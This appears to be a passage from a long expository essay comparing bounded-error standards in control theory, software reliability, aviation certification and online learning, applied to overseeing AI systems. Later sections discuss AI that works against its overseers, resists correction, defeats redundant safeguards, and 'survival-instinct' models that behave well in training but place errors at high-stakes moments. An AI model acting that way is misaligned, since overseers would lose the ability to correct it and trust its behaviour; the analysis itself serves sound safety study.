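For a linear system like the boat, good behaviour in still air settles the matter. If the error dies out when nothing disturbs it, then small disturbances cause only small errors. Dashkovskiy (2025), in *Introduction to input-to-state stability*, notes that this is not true in general. Sontag gives an example in which the error changes at the rate

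$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + (x^2+1)\,w$$

With $w = 0$, any error shrinks to zero. With $w$ held at 1, the error changes at a rate of $x^2 - x + 1$, which is never below 0.75, so the error always grows. It becomes infinite after about 2.4 units of time. Even a disturbance that dies away can make the error grow without bound. If the error starts at about 1.4 and the disturbance is $1/\sqrt{2t+2}$, the error is $\sqrt{2t+2}$. At $t = 49$, the disturbance has fallen to 0.1 and the error has reached 10.

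A designer can produce this system by an ordinary method, cancelling the awkward part of a machine's behaviour and steering what is left. The design works perfectly without disturbances, but a little noise in the motor ruins it. Sontag's repair adds a term, $-x$, to the command sent to the motor. The rate becomes $-2x - x^3 + (x^2+1)w$. The cubic term grows faster with $x$ than the disturbance term, and with $w$ held at 1 an error that starts at zero settles at about 0.57. Sontag also proved in 1989 that, for a broad class of systems, if some feedback makes the error die out in the absence of disturbances, a redesigned feedback makes the system input-to-state stable against disturbances of its actuators, the parts that carry out the controller's commands.

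A robot arm can also be stable in calm conditions and unstable when disturbed. In *Input to State Stability and Related Notions*, Sontag describes a standard controller that brings the arm to any fixed position. With the same controller, some targets that move only within a limited range cause a resonance that makes the arm's motion grow without limit, and tests using only fixed positions would not reveal this.

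Controllers that switch abruptly between actions can pass a widely used check and still let errors grow without limit. Grüne and Kellett (2014), in *ISS-Lyapunov Functions for Discontinuous Discrete-Time Systems*, constructed a system that passes the check because its error at least halves in the next step whenever it is at least as large as the disturbance. With a constant disturbance of 1 and a starting error of 0.5, however, the error runs 2, 0.25, 4, 0.125, 8 and so on, with peaks that double each time. The check covers only large errors, and this system turns small errors into much larger ones. Grüne and Kellett fix this by adding a limit on how far the error can jump when it is small compared with the disturbance.

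### Safe sets and barrier functions

Often the boat's exact position does not matter as long as it does not hit anything. Suppose there are rocks 10 metres away on both sides. The engineer then defines a safe set, the states in which the boat is at most 10 metres from the line, and tries to make sure that a boat inside it never leaves. Engineers call a set with this property forward invariant. It plays the same part as the invariant in the proof about the tank. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to Lamport's safety properties and to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s. Nagumo showed that a system whose state changes smoothly will stay inside the set if the state never moves outward at any point on the edge.

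A barrier function $h$ measures the room that is left. It is positive inside the safe set, zero on the edge and negative outside, so for the boat $h(x) = 10 - |x|$. A system that moves in steps stays inside if the controller can always choose an action for which

$$h(x_{t+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(x_t)$$

where $\eta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks. *Safe Control Design through Risk-Tunable Control Barrier Functions* (2023) uses the condition in this form. With $\eta = 0$ the boat may never get closer to the rocks than it is now. With $\eta = 0.5$ it may use up half of the remaining room in each minute, and with $\eta = 1$ it may use all of it.

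A second controller can correct the boat with the faulty autopilot, $a = 1.01$, by adding a push $u_t$. With $\eta = 1$, it only has to keep $1.01x_t + u_t$ between $-9$ and $9$ for the boat to stay within 10 metres of the line, even in a full gust. Without this controller, the boat could drift 2.1 million metres. The controller does nothing while the boat is within 8.9 metres of the line, and at 10 metres it has to push back by 1.1.

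This arrangement combines the two standards. The boat may wander inside the channel without failing, but the permitted number of violations at the edge is zero. Older methods were much stricter, because they made every smaller region inside the safe set invariant too. A boat that had once been 4 metres from the line could then never come within 3 metres of it. Ames and colleagues require only that the boat never cross the outer edge. Their filter takes the action proposed by any other controller and changes it only as much as safety requires. Engineers have used barrier functions of this kind on cars, drones and walking robots. The filter doesn't need the reasons behind a proposed action, which makes the idea attractive when the other controller is a program that nobody fully understands.

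The edge of the safe set sometimes has to be closer than the rocks. Suppose the second controller can push the boat back by at most 1.1 metres a minute. Beyond 10 metres, it may be unable to stop the boat from moving further out. At 11 metres, for example, a steady full gust and the faulty autopilot together push the boat out by 1.11 metres a minute, which is more than the controller can correct. The safe set would therefore have to end at 10 metres even if the rocks were 15 metres away. A designer who wants to exclude catastrophes has to put the edge where correction is still certain to work, which may be well before any harm occurs.

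Ames and colleagues point out that noise and model errors can push a real system out of its safe set, and that their controllers will then drive it back. This holds only if the controller is still strong enough outside the set. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) extends the theory of safe sets to include disturbances. In the boat's case, if gusts reach 1.5 metres instead of the expected 1 and the controller is strong enough, the boat ends up at most 10.5 metres from the line. It passes its 10-metre limit by no more than the extra half metre in the gusts. That is good enough for a channel with some spare room, but not if the rocks begin at exactly 10 metres.

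### Which assumptions survive in a system that learns and plans

All these guarantees require a known model, disturbances of limited size, actuators that do what the controller commands, and sensors that report the true state. An AI system can undermine each of these conditions in a different way.

The model matters because the limit on the error, $1/(1-a)$, is very sensitive when $a$ is close to 1. It is 33 metres for $a = 0.97$, 50 for 0.98 and 100 for 0.99, and at 1 there is no limit. Engineers measure a machine and leave a margin in case their measurements are off. In a system that keeps learning, $a$ itself can change. If each update raised it by 0.0001, a system that began at 0.9 would lose its guarantee after 1,000 updates, although no single update would make a noticeable difference. Freezing the system between updates and proving the limit again after each one would restore the guarantee.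 This is practical for a small controller, but nobody has the equation for a large language model. The model's weights and input determine the probabilities of its next words, but no known formula relates those probabilities to the harm the words do.

The theory can cover learning when the task is narrow enough. *Remarks on input to state stability of perturbed gradient flows* (2021) applies Sontag's definition to gradient descent, the step-by-step improvement by which many programs learn, in the case of a program learning a feedback controller. The disturbance is the error in each step. If the learning process is input-to-state stable, small errors in the steps leave the program near the best setting instead of carrying it further and further away. But "best" is defined by the objective the program is given, so a faulty objective does not appear in the inequality as an error.

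A system that can plan may break the assumption that disturbances are random. A boat pushed by random gusts with nobody steering has less than one chance in 100 million of being more than 200 metres off course after 1,000 minutes. If something chose the gusts to push the boat off course, it would be 1,000 metres off every time. Guarantees based on averages therefore fail against a system that works against its overseers. The worst-case limits in this theory still hold, since they already allow for the most damaging sequence of gusts, but only if the limit on each gust is real. A bank can enforce such a limit by capping an AI agent's spending at $100 a day. However well the agent plans, it can't lose more than that each day unless it finds a way to raise the cap or spend from another account. A cap on the number of emails it sends gives much less protection, because there is no limit to the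 harm one email can do.

The actuators have to be strong enough and fast enough. If the second controller on the faulty boat could push by only 1.0 instead of 1.1, a steady full gust would carry the boat from 10 metres to about 210,000 metres in 1,000 minutes. Chin and colleagues call the general requirement "requisite variety", meaning that a control system needs enough capacity, including reaction time, to deal with whatever gets in its way. Delay alone can turn a good correction into a bad one. If an autopilot subtracts the whole measured deviation every minute and its reading is current, only the effect of the latest gust remains. With a reading one minute old, the boat swings from side to side without settling, and with a reading two minutes old, the swings grow by about 15% a minute. An autopilot that subtracts only a tenth of the deviation can cope with readings up to 15 minutes old.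 Overseers who need weeks to retrain a model face a similar delay, and strong corrections based on old evidence may make matters worse. If the model can also resist being changed, the assumption that the actuators are strong and fast enough fails altogether.

Sensors are the hardest part. Engineers can allow for a sensor that is slightly wrong. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) develops barrier functions for systems whose state can be measured only approximately. If readings can be off by half a metre, the second controller starts pushing back at a reading of 8.4 metres instead of 8.9. This works because the sensor's error has a known limit. But if the instrument reads 2 metres too low, the boat is 10.9 metres from the line when the controller first reacts, already past the point of no return. Integral action doesn't help, because it brings the measured error to zero and leaves the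 true error equal to the sensor's error.

When overseers train an AI system on their own approval, as the user of the party planner did, the sensor's error depends on the system it is measuring. Sontag discusses the small-gain theorem, which applies to such loops. One input-to-state stable system can safely feed another, but if the second system's output also flows back to the first, the loop is guaranteed to be stable only if the total amplification around it is small enough. Suppose the overseers' assessment of an AI system has an error of its own, which keeps 90% of its size at each step and adds the system's current error. On its own, each of the two errors is at most ten times the largest disturbance that reaches it. If a share $c$ of the overseers' error flows back into the system's behaviour, for example through training on their mistaken judgements, the loop is stable only if $10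 \times 10 \times c$ is below 1, so $c$ must be below 1%. At 4%, both errors eventually grow by 10% at every step, even though each part is input-to-state stable on its own.

The overseers can break this loop by using measurements that the system cannot alter. For instance, an auditor who reads the bank's own records does not depend on what an AI bookkeeper reports. Such records exist for money, electricity and computing time, but not for whether a piece of advice was honest.

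## How software and safety engineering set the tolerated level of error

A website's errors are easy to count because a separate monitoring program can record whether each request succeeded. The engineers who keep Google's services running routinely use these counts to apply a bounded-error standard. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of their handbook, explains the method. A service's managers set a reliability target, and the difference between that target and 100% is the service's "error budget". A target of 99.9% leaves a budget of 0.1%, which allows 43.2 minutes of downtime in thirty days.

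Google usually counts failed requests instead of minutes of downtime, because a service that runs worldwide is rarely down everywhere at once. A service that receives 2.5 million requests a day can fail up to 250 of them and still meet a 99.99% target.

New code adds features but also breaks things, so changes use up much of the error budget. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes. Its sample policy is for an online game with a budget of 1,000 errors per million requests over four weeks. If errors over the past four weeks exceed this budget, the team stops every release except security fixes and the most urgent repairs until the game is back within budget. If one incident uses up more than a fifth of the budget, the team must investigate it and give top priority to at least one fix for the root cause.

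The handbook calls this stopping and restarting of releases "bang/bang" control, the on-off switching of a simple thermostat. It also describes gentler responses, such as slowing releases when the budget is nearly gone. In one set of thresholds Google published, the engineers first get an automatic alert, then ask the developers for help, and block releases only if the 30-day budget runs out before anyone has found the root cause.

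Google wants a service to exceed its reliability target, but not by much, because each improvement may cost 100 times as much as the previous one. In the handbook's example, moving from 99.9% to 99.99% is worth $900 to a service with revenue of $1 million, so the team should not make the change if it costs more than that. Users might not notice the improvement anyway, because their phones and internet connections fail more often than the service does. By this reasoning, a team whose service never fails has probably spent too much on reliability or released too few features.

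A count of failed requests gives every failure equal weight, so it cannot be the only standard. The handbook describes an app that stores people's contacts. If some profile pictures fail to load, engineers fix the problem while the app keeps running. If the app shows one user's private contacts to another, it is appropriate to take the whole service down until they have dealt with the cause. They accept that every request will fail during that time in order to prevent even a few more leaks, which are worse.

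### From fault to failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) divides the path to a failure into three stages. A fault causes an error, which is a wrong state inside the system, and the error leads to a failure if it reaches users as incorrect service. This meaning of "error" is narrower than the one control engineers use.

Suppose a payroll program contains the wrong tax rate for employees aged 65 or over. This fault is dormant until somebody on the payroll turns 65. The program then calculates the wrong pay, which is an error. The error becomes a failure only if the program pays the wrong amount before a clerk corrects it. That failure can cause trouble in other systems. For instance, the employee's bank may refuse a rent payment.

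A system can therefore contain many faults and errors but seldom fail. Avižienis and colleagues call a system dependable if it can avoid failures that are "more frequent and more severe than is acceptable". This is a bounded-error standard that limits both frequency and severity. They warn that unjustifiably strict limits can ruin a project. Their example is the Advanced Automation System, an American air traffic control project that wasted $1.5 billion. Its original specification allowed three seconds of complete outage a year, and the new contract of 1994 allowed five minutes, 100 times as long.

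Engineers can interrupt the path from fault to failure in several places. One method is containment, which divides a system into parts so that an error in one cannot spread to the others. For example, a web browser can run each page as a separate program so that one page crashing doesn't crash the rest. Another method is restarting, which discards a program's internal state, including any errors in it, and begins again from a state known to be good. Restarting doesn't remove the fault, but it often works because, according to Avižienis and colleagues, most of the faults left in large, complex software become active only under rare combinations of internal state and outside requests. The restarted program is unlikely to meet the same combination again soon. Neither method can undo the effects a failure has already had outside the system, such as money wrongly paid out by a payroll program.

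A restart also depends on somebody or something noticing that it is needed. In 1974, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra described self-stabilising systems, which avoid this requirement. Such a system may start in any state, but it must reach correct behaviour in a finite number of steps and stay correct unless something disturbs it again.

One of his examples is a ring of machines that take turns, so that exactly one machine has the turn at any moment. Suppose there are four machines, A, B, C and D, each holding a number from 0 to 3. Each of B, C and D compares its number with that of the machine before it. If the numbers differ, the machine has the turn, and it ends its turn by copying the previous machine's number. A instead has the turn when its number equals D's, and it ends its turn by adding 1 to its number, with 3 going back to 0. If all four hold 2, only A has the turn. When A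 changes its number to 3, the turn passes to B, then to C, then to D and back to A.

Now suppose a power surge changes the numbers to 2, 0, 3 and 1. B, C and D all have the turn at once, which is an error. If B moves first, the numbers become 2, 2, 3 and 1. If C moves next, they become 2, 2, 2 and 1. Only D now has the turn, so the ring is working correctly again. No machine detected the error or looked at more than one other machine. With these rules, the ring recovers from any set of numbers, in whatever order the machines move, as long as they move one at a time.

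Recovery in finitely many steps does not by itself meet the bounded-error standard, because it may come too late. If having the turn means permission to send a train into a tunnel, even one moment when two turns exist could kill people. Dijkstra's method also assumes that the surge scrambles only the numbers and leaves the rules intact. An AI model's behaviour depends on weights learned in training, so if the fault is in the weights, the rules themselves are wrong. Restarting the model clears its current conversation but leaves the fault in the weights.

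### One limit for each level of severity

Aviation regulators set a different limit for each level of harm. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration for makers of large aircraft, sorts "failure conditions" by their effect on the aircraft and the people in or near it:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest tolerated probability per flight hour, on average |
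|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort for passengers | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly with injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | about 1 in 1 billion |

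There is no limit on how often failures that don't affect safety, such as a broken entertainment screen, may occur. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the figure of one in a billion comes from the overall aim of less than one accident caused by system failures per 10 million flight hours. If a typical large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each can have only a hundredth of that probability.

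A limit of one in a billion still allows some failures. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a failure with this probability has about a 10% chance of happening at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. If all 100 failure conditions were exactly at the limit, the fleet would have about ten disasters in that time.

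Besides requiring that catastrophic failures have a low probability, the FAA requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe. Designers have to assume that any component can fail during any flight, however unlikely that is. A "single failure" includes any set of failures that nobody can show to be independent, so if one leak could disable two pumps, losing both to that leak counts as a single failure. The FAA makes narrow exceptions, such as for failures so physically implausible that it never expects them to occur. The rule protects against mistakes in the probability calculations. If engineers overlook something, their estimate may be wrong by a factor of a thousand, but a second, independent safeguard can still save the aircraft.

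A backup is no use if it has already failed without anyone noticing. For hidden failures that could contribute to a disaster, the FAA therefore expects designers to limit the time until somebody finds them. One accepted method is to keep the failure rate multiplied by that time at or below 1 in 1,000. If a backup fails once in 100,000 hours, a check every 100 hours is enough. If the main system fails once in a million hours, the probability of losing it while the backup is out is then at most

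$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000} \text{ per hour}$$

With a check only every 10,000 hours, the probability could be 100 times higher. Correction latency is therefore part of the calculation for the worst failures as well as minor ones.

A fixed limit gives a designer no reason to do more after meeting it. British safety law adds that risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In a 1949 case about a coal mine, the Court of Appeal held that an employer must take a precaution unless the money, time or trouble it requires is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. A factory that already has few accidents must still fit a £500 guard if the guard is likely to save someone's hand, but it need not spend £50 million to prevent one bruise. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*,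 argues that measuring software reliability is important for showing that a system's risks meet this test. Where such measurement is possible, a developer who only follows a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk. But Ashmore does not expect measurement to be practical in every case.

### How much testing one in a billion would take

Suppose that a system has a constant probability $\lambda$ of catastrophe per hour. The probability that it runs for $T$ hours without one is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To show with 95% confidence that $\lambda$ is below one in a billion, testers need a run so long that a system exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of completing it:

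$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05, \qquad T = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{10^{-9}} \approx 3 \text{ billion hours}$$

That is about 342,000 years without a failure. By the same formula, Controller B's first nine years at the chemical plant show with 95% confidence only that catastrophes happen less than once every three years on average.

Testing many copies of a system at once shortens the wait for a failure, but not by enough. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait more than a million years on average for a failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion. In their analysis, someone with no prior opinion of a system who sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing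 should give it a 50% chance of running for another 1,000.

Correcting faults during testing doesn't solve the problem, because the faults that cause frequent failures appear first and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini report that for a military-style command and control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation. A repair can also introduce a worse fault. Butler and Finelli extrapolate from a program in another experiment and estimate that finding the last fault that had to be removed would take about 340,000 years.

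Engineers get very reliable hardware by combining less reliable parts, and they have tried the same with software. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, each version fails once in a million runs, and the system uses the majority output. If the versions fail independently and run once a second, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. But Butler and Finelli show that without independence, the probability of failure could be as high as 1% per hour. They describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that defeats one team's program is more likely to defeat another's.

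### What engineers rely on instead, and whether AI developers have it

The FAA accepts development assurance for systems too complex to test exhaustively. At each stage, developers check that the requirements are complete and correct and that the design meets them, and the checks are stricter where a malfunction would do more harm. Littlewood and Strigini note that the limit of one in a billion does not cover software faults. Aircraft makers therefore calculate failure probabilities for parts that break or wear out, and support their software mainly with evidence of how they developed it.

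Littlewood and Strigini doubt that a good development process can justify claims of extreme reliability. If a method has succeeded in all of its $n$ uses, someone with no other information should put its chance of succeeding next time at $(n+1)/(n+2)$, so ten successes out of ten leave about an 8% chance that the next product will fall short. They recommend simple designs that differ as little as possible from trusted ones. Proofs that rely on invariants can help, but only as far as the model fits the world. Engineers of physical systems can also add a safety margin, such as making a beam stronger than it needs to be. Software has no general equivalent because it fails on particular combinations of events, not when a measurable load gets too high.

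AI developers can use error budgets with little change when mistakes are frequent, visible and minor. If a new version of a chatbot gives too many users broken links, its developer can go back to the old version. Developers can also use containment, for example by capping how much an AI system can spend.

Redundancy is harder to carry over to AI. A developer can have one AI model check another's work, but two models that learned from much the same text may make the same mistakes. Under the FAA's definition, those mistakes would count as a single failure until the developer had shown that the models fail independently. Aviation's calculations also treat failures as accidental, and the FAA excludes sabotage from the external events that a safety analysis considers. An AI system that worked against its overseers could disable both safeguards on purpose, so multiplying their small probabilities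 of failure would be a poor way to estimate the risk.

Development assurance has no close equivalent for trained models. An aircraft maker can trace a requirement to the lines of code that meet it and the tests that check them, but a trained model has no such lines. A new training run can also change the model's behaviour in unintended ways, which makes it hard to improve a trusted design in small steps.

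Many safety systems include people, and AI developers could directly copy how aviation tests this part of the system. The FAA considers it infeasible to put a probability on flight crew errors. Instead, it expects manufacturers to verify, in a simulator if necessary, that the crew will notice a warning and can respond in time, and to change the design if the crew can't. A developer could test the people who oversee an AI system in the same way, by planting dangerous actions among ordinary ones and measuring how many the overseers stop before any harm would occur.

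AI developers can accumulate operating hours quickly because software is easy to copy. A million copies of a model running at once would accumulate three billion hours in about four months. Those hours would be evidence of a one-in-a-billion failure rate only if somebody recognised every serious failure and future use resembled past use. The model would also have to stay unchanged, since any update could introduce a new fault. The hours would count for less if the copies mostly did similar work, because they would be testing the same few situations repeatedly. If the hours came from real use, a catastrophe might be the first sign that the rate was too high.

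Parts that act rarely are easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system makes only one decision a month, and testers can check each decision in a tenth of a second, the average wait to the first failure falls from more than a million years to 16 days. A safeguard that only checks an AI agent's rare requests to move very large sums might come close to this case. But its testers would need realistic requests and a reliable way to tell which ones it should refuse.

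Conventional engineering therefore applies a bounded-error standard to minor failures, and even gives teams an allowance of some of them to use up, but it requires the probability of catastrophic failures to be close to zero and forbids designs in which a single failure could cause a disaster. The fact that all software makes mistakes doesn't justify tolerating AI errors that kill people, because the rules that allow those mistakes cover only minor failures. A guarantee of zero catastrophes, however, is more than aviation regulators require. To meet the aviation standard, an AI developer would need at least two safeguards, each able to prevent a catastrophe by itself, and good evidence that nothing, including the AI system, could defeat both at once.

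## Average error and total error over many decisions

An error budget or a limit per flight hour caps how often a finished system may fail. A system that is still learning makes more mistakes early on than later, so learning theorists usually add up its losses over a whole run. They measure its regret, the gap between what the system achieved and what it would have achieved by following a reference policy, a rule for choosing an action in every situation.

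Suppose a program sorts a company's post, and the reference policy is to do what the company's best clerk would do. After 100 letters the program has made 20 mistakes and the clerk would have made 10, so the regret is 10. After 10,000 letters the program has made 1,100 mistakes and the clerk would have made 1,000, so the regret is 100. Total regret has grown tenfold, but regret per letter has fallen from 0.1 to 0.01. Regret here grows with $\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of decisions. Theorists call regret sublinear if it grows more slowly than $T$, which means that the average regret per decision shrinks towards zero.

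Christiano argues in *Online guarantees and AI control* that online guarantees suit AI better than the more familiar "batch" guarantees. A batch guarantee covers only new cases drawn from the same distribution as the training cases, and real cases rarely are. An online guarantee means that, for any sequence of cases, the total quality of a program's predictions will be close to that of the best fixed predictor in some comparison class, such as all the strategies a person could carry out.

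The regret a learner can't avoid depends on whether it can judge options without trying them. Suppose the sorting program has 1,000 candidate rules, one of which is always right. If it can check every rule's answer after each letter, it can follow the majority of the rules that have made no mistakes. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, so the program makes at most nine mistakes. If it finds out only whether the rule it used was right, it may have to try 999 wrong rules first. In general, regret grows with the logarithm of the number of options when the learner can check them all, and in proportion to that number when it can check only the one it used. Trying 999 wrong rules does little harm in a post room, but a controller at a chemical plant can't safely learn about its valves that way.

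### Christiano's low-stakes setting

Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. Only the system's average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. If the system starts to misbehave, its overseers can retrain it before anything irreversible happens. This requires that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people.

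His formal version compares the system with an aligned model, meaning one that acts as its overseers would want. Let $U_t(y)$ be the expected utility if the system gives output $y$ at step $t$ and behaves like an aligned model from then on. Let $\rho$ be the largest difference that any one output can make to this utility. Let $k$ be the correction latency, counted in decisions, so that the system can learn from everything up to step $t$ before it makes decision $t+k$. The goal is

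$$\text{total loss compared with an aligned model} \;\le\; O(\rho\,k\sqrt{T})$$

where $O$ means "at most some fixed multiple of".

Suppose a shop's AI model decides on refunds. A bad decision costs at most $10 more than an aligned model's decision would, and retraining takes effect after 100 decisions. If the fixed multiple is 1, the limits are as follows:

| Decisions | Limit on total loss | Limit per decision |
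|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $100,000 | $10 |
| 1 million | $1 million | $1 |
| 100 million | $10 million | 10 cents |

The limit in the top row doesn't help, because the shop could never lose more than $10 per decision anyway. In general, the formula is useful only when $T$ exceeds $k^2$, and it becomes more useful as $T$ grows. If an aligned model would earn the shop $2 per decision, the limit after 100 million decisions is 5% of the $200 million that model would have earned.

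Slow retraining greatly weakens the guarantee. The model described earlier, which makes 1,000 decisions an hour and takes a week to correct, has a $k$ of 168,000. At that speed, it would take about 3,200 years to make $k^2$ decisions. Real losses could be far below the limit, but the formula would not guarantee that.

High stakes make the guarantee useless. If one decision could lose $10 million, the limit after 100 million decisions would be $10 trillion. Christiano says the bound is meaningful only if $\rho k$, the total damage a system can do before retraining, is small relative to the total value at stake.

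His argument that the goal is attainable starts by splitting the total loss into single steps. Let $y_t$ be the system's output and $y_t^*$ the output of an aligned model in the same situation. Because $U_t$ assumes aligned behaviour from the next step on, an aligned output at step $t+1$ preserves whatever value remained after step $t$, so $U_{t+1}(y_{t+1}^*) = U_t(y_t)$. Adding up the steps gives

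$$U_1(y_1^*) - U_T(y_T) \;=\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[\,U_t(y_t^*) - U_t(y_t)\,\bigr]$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary regret, which learning algorithms can keep small. Mathematicians have proved a $\sqrt{T}$ limit on regret for stochastic gradient descent, the form of gradient descent that developers use for neural networks, but only when the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, which a neural network's loss is not. Christiano still expects a similar limit in practice, because he needs the system to match only the best model that training can find. His argument is heuristic, and he says he would revise it if experiments contradicted it.

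The argument also requires overseers to compute $U_t$, which they can't do, because the best decision may depend on facts that nobody will learn for years. Christiano chose the low-stakes setting partly to isolate this difficulty. With low stakes, a system may do badly on unfamiliar inputs for a while, but retraining limits the damage. The main remaining problem is finding a good objective to train on.

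He warns that such a situation can still be very risky. In a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of tiny steps, things could get steadily worse if people didn't understand the steps. Suppose a bank's AI model keeps rewording its loan contracts, and each change costs customers $1 without anyone noticing. The overseers record no loss, so retraining corrects nothing. After a million changes, these errors add up to a $1 million loss for customers, ten times what the formula allows if retraining takes effect after 100 decisions.

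A designer also cannot establish low stakes by looking at typical decisions. Suppose a disaster requires 100 safety locks to be open at once, and each decision can open one. Opening the first 99 does almost no harm by Christiano's measure, because an aligned model would close them again, but opening the last one causes the disaster. The designer therefore has to show that the system can never reach a situation where a single decision would be disastrous, which takes the kind of proof about reachable states that a zero-error standard requires.

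### Mistakes saved for the decisions that matter

Outside the low-stakes setting, a low total error is much less reassuring. Christiano raises the problem himself in *Online guarantees and AI control*. He imagines a predictor that is at least as good as any person overall and much better at predicting some trivial detail. It gains a "point" each time it gets the detail right, and it uses up a point by making a completely wrong prediction whenever somebody relies on it for an important decision.

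Suppose a predictor makes a million predictions, of which 1,000 are important. A person would get 90% of them right and make 100,000 mistakes. The predictor gets 95% of the trivial ones right and all the important ones wrong, so it makes 50,950 mistakes, about half as many as the person.

Counting important mistakes more heavily works when important decisions keep coming up, provided that the overseers know which ones are important. If each important mistake counts as 100 ordinary ones, the person's total loss is 109,900 and the predictor's is 149,950, so the predictor now does worse. But the largest possible loss on one prediction, $\rho$, is also 100 times larger, so a regret limit of $\rho\sqrt{T}$ would let the predictor fall 100,000 behind the person. It is only about 40,000 behind, which is within the limit. With 100 times as many predictions in the same proportions, it would be about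 4 million behind and the limit would be 1 million.

Christiano himself proposes to fix this problem by comparing the predictor with simple modifications of itself. One is a team in which a person consults the predictor but uses ordinary human judgement for important decisions. In the example, the team would make 50,050 mistakes, 900 fewer than the predictor alone. A guarantee that the predictor does as well as the team would seem to rule out the predictor's behaviour, since the team's improvement is so easy to make.

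The same arithmetic limits this repair, which Christiano calls "an unsatisfying approach, to say the least". A regret of $\sqrt{T}$ allows 1,000 extra mistakes in a million predictions, and the predictor makes only 900 more than the team, which is within the guarantee. Over 100 million predictions in the same proportions, the predictor would make 90,000 more mistakes than the team and the guarantee would allow only 10,000, so the repair would work. But if only ten decisions ever matter, the predictor can get all ten wrong however long the run is, because the permitted regret keeps growing while the important mistakes never exceed ten. The repair also helps only if the team can recognise an important decision when it comes.

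Christiano considers the point-saving predictor very unnatural, and his example shows only that a guarantee about total error does not rule it out. But his Arbital essay on adversarial errors describes how errors might really fall at the worst moments. Training keeps models that perform well. A model might do so because it has the properties its developers want, or because it has something like a survival instinct and recognises that it must perform well to survive. The second kind might behave differently once the stakes were high or its survival no longer depended on its score. Christiano expects that continued training would eventually favour honest models, because it would penalise the others for each lapse. That would limit the number of lapses, which is enough only if people can recover from each one.

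An AI's errors can be badly placed even if it has no survival instinct. Christiano gives an example based on one of his proposals for checking an AI's answers. Overseers ask whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is odd or even. They ask the same question about each half of the range and check that the three answers are consistent. They choose one half at random, split it again and continue until they reach a single number, which a person can check. Suppose the AI's only mistake is to think that 1 is prime. Its answers are wrong for the whole range and for every smaller range that includes 1, so they are all consistent with each other. The overseers discover the mistake only if their random choices lead them to the number 1, which has a probability of 1 in 8,000.

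The example also shows that a guarantee can allow many more bad decisions than the number of mistakes it states. A learner can correct an error only after somebody tells it about the error. If overseers check 1% of decisions at random, then on average the learner makes 99 unchecked bad decisions for each one that is checked. A guarantee of at most ten mistakes, counting only those reported to the learner, therefore allows about 1,000 bad decisions. If a developer stops training a model and releases it, there is no guarantee, because the model may repeat the same mistake indefinitely.

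Christiano sees three ways to respond. Researchers could abandon learning from labelled examples, which he thinks would be a massive handicap. They could try to understand it well enough to predict when errors will occur, which may be impossible. He prefers the third option, which is to build systems that still work when a few errors fall in the worst places. In the prime-number example, that would mean directing checks towards the answers most likely to be surprising, instead of choosing answers to check at random.

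### When good episodes cancel bad ones

A total can also mislead if it lets caution on one occasion offset harm on another. Suppose a factory is allowed to emit up to 10 tonnes of a pollutant a day and alternates between 5 and 15 tonnes. Its excess over the limit is $-5$ tonnes one day and $+5$ the next, so its total excess after 1,000 days is zero. If we count only the days when it broke the limit, the total excess is 2,500 tonnes.

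This difference matters in the usual mathematical model of safe learning, the constrained Markov decision process. A learner tries to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its expected cost below a limit. It works in episodes and returns to a starting position after each one. If $c_i$ is the expected cost in episode $i$ and $\tau$ is the limit, the two ways of adding up violations over $K$ episodes are

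$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}(c_i-\tau) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{K}\max(0,\;c_i-\tau)$$

*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) described the first sum as allowing "error cancellations". A limit on the second sum also limits the first, but the reverse does not generally hold.

Many learning algorithms in this field alternate as the factory does. They penalize violations, raising the penalty after each violation and lowering it after each cautious episode. The penalty is in effect a running total of past errors, much like the integral term in a controller, and it can make the learner oscillate in the same way. While the penalty is low, the learner breaks the limit to earn more reward. The penalty then rises until the learner is more cautious than it needs to be, and the cycle starts again.

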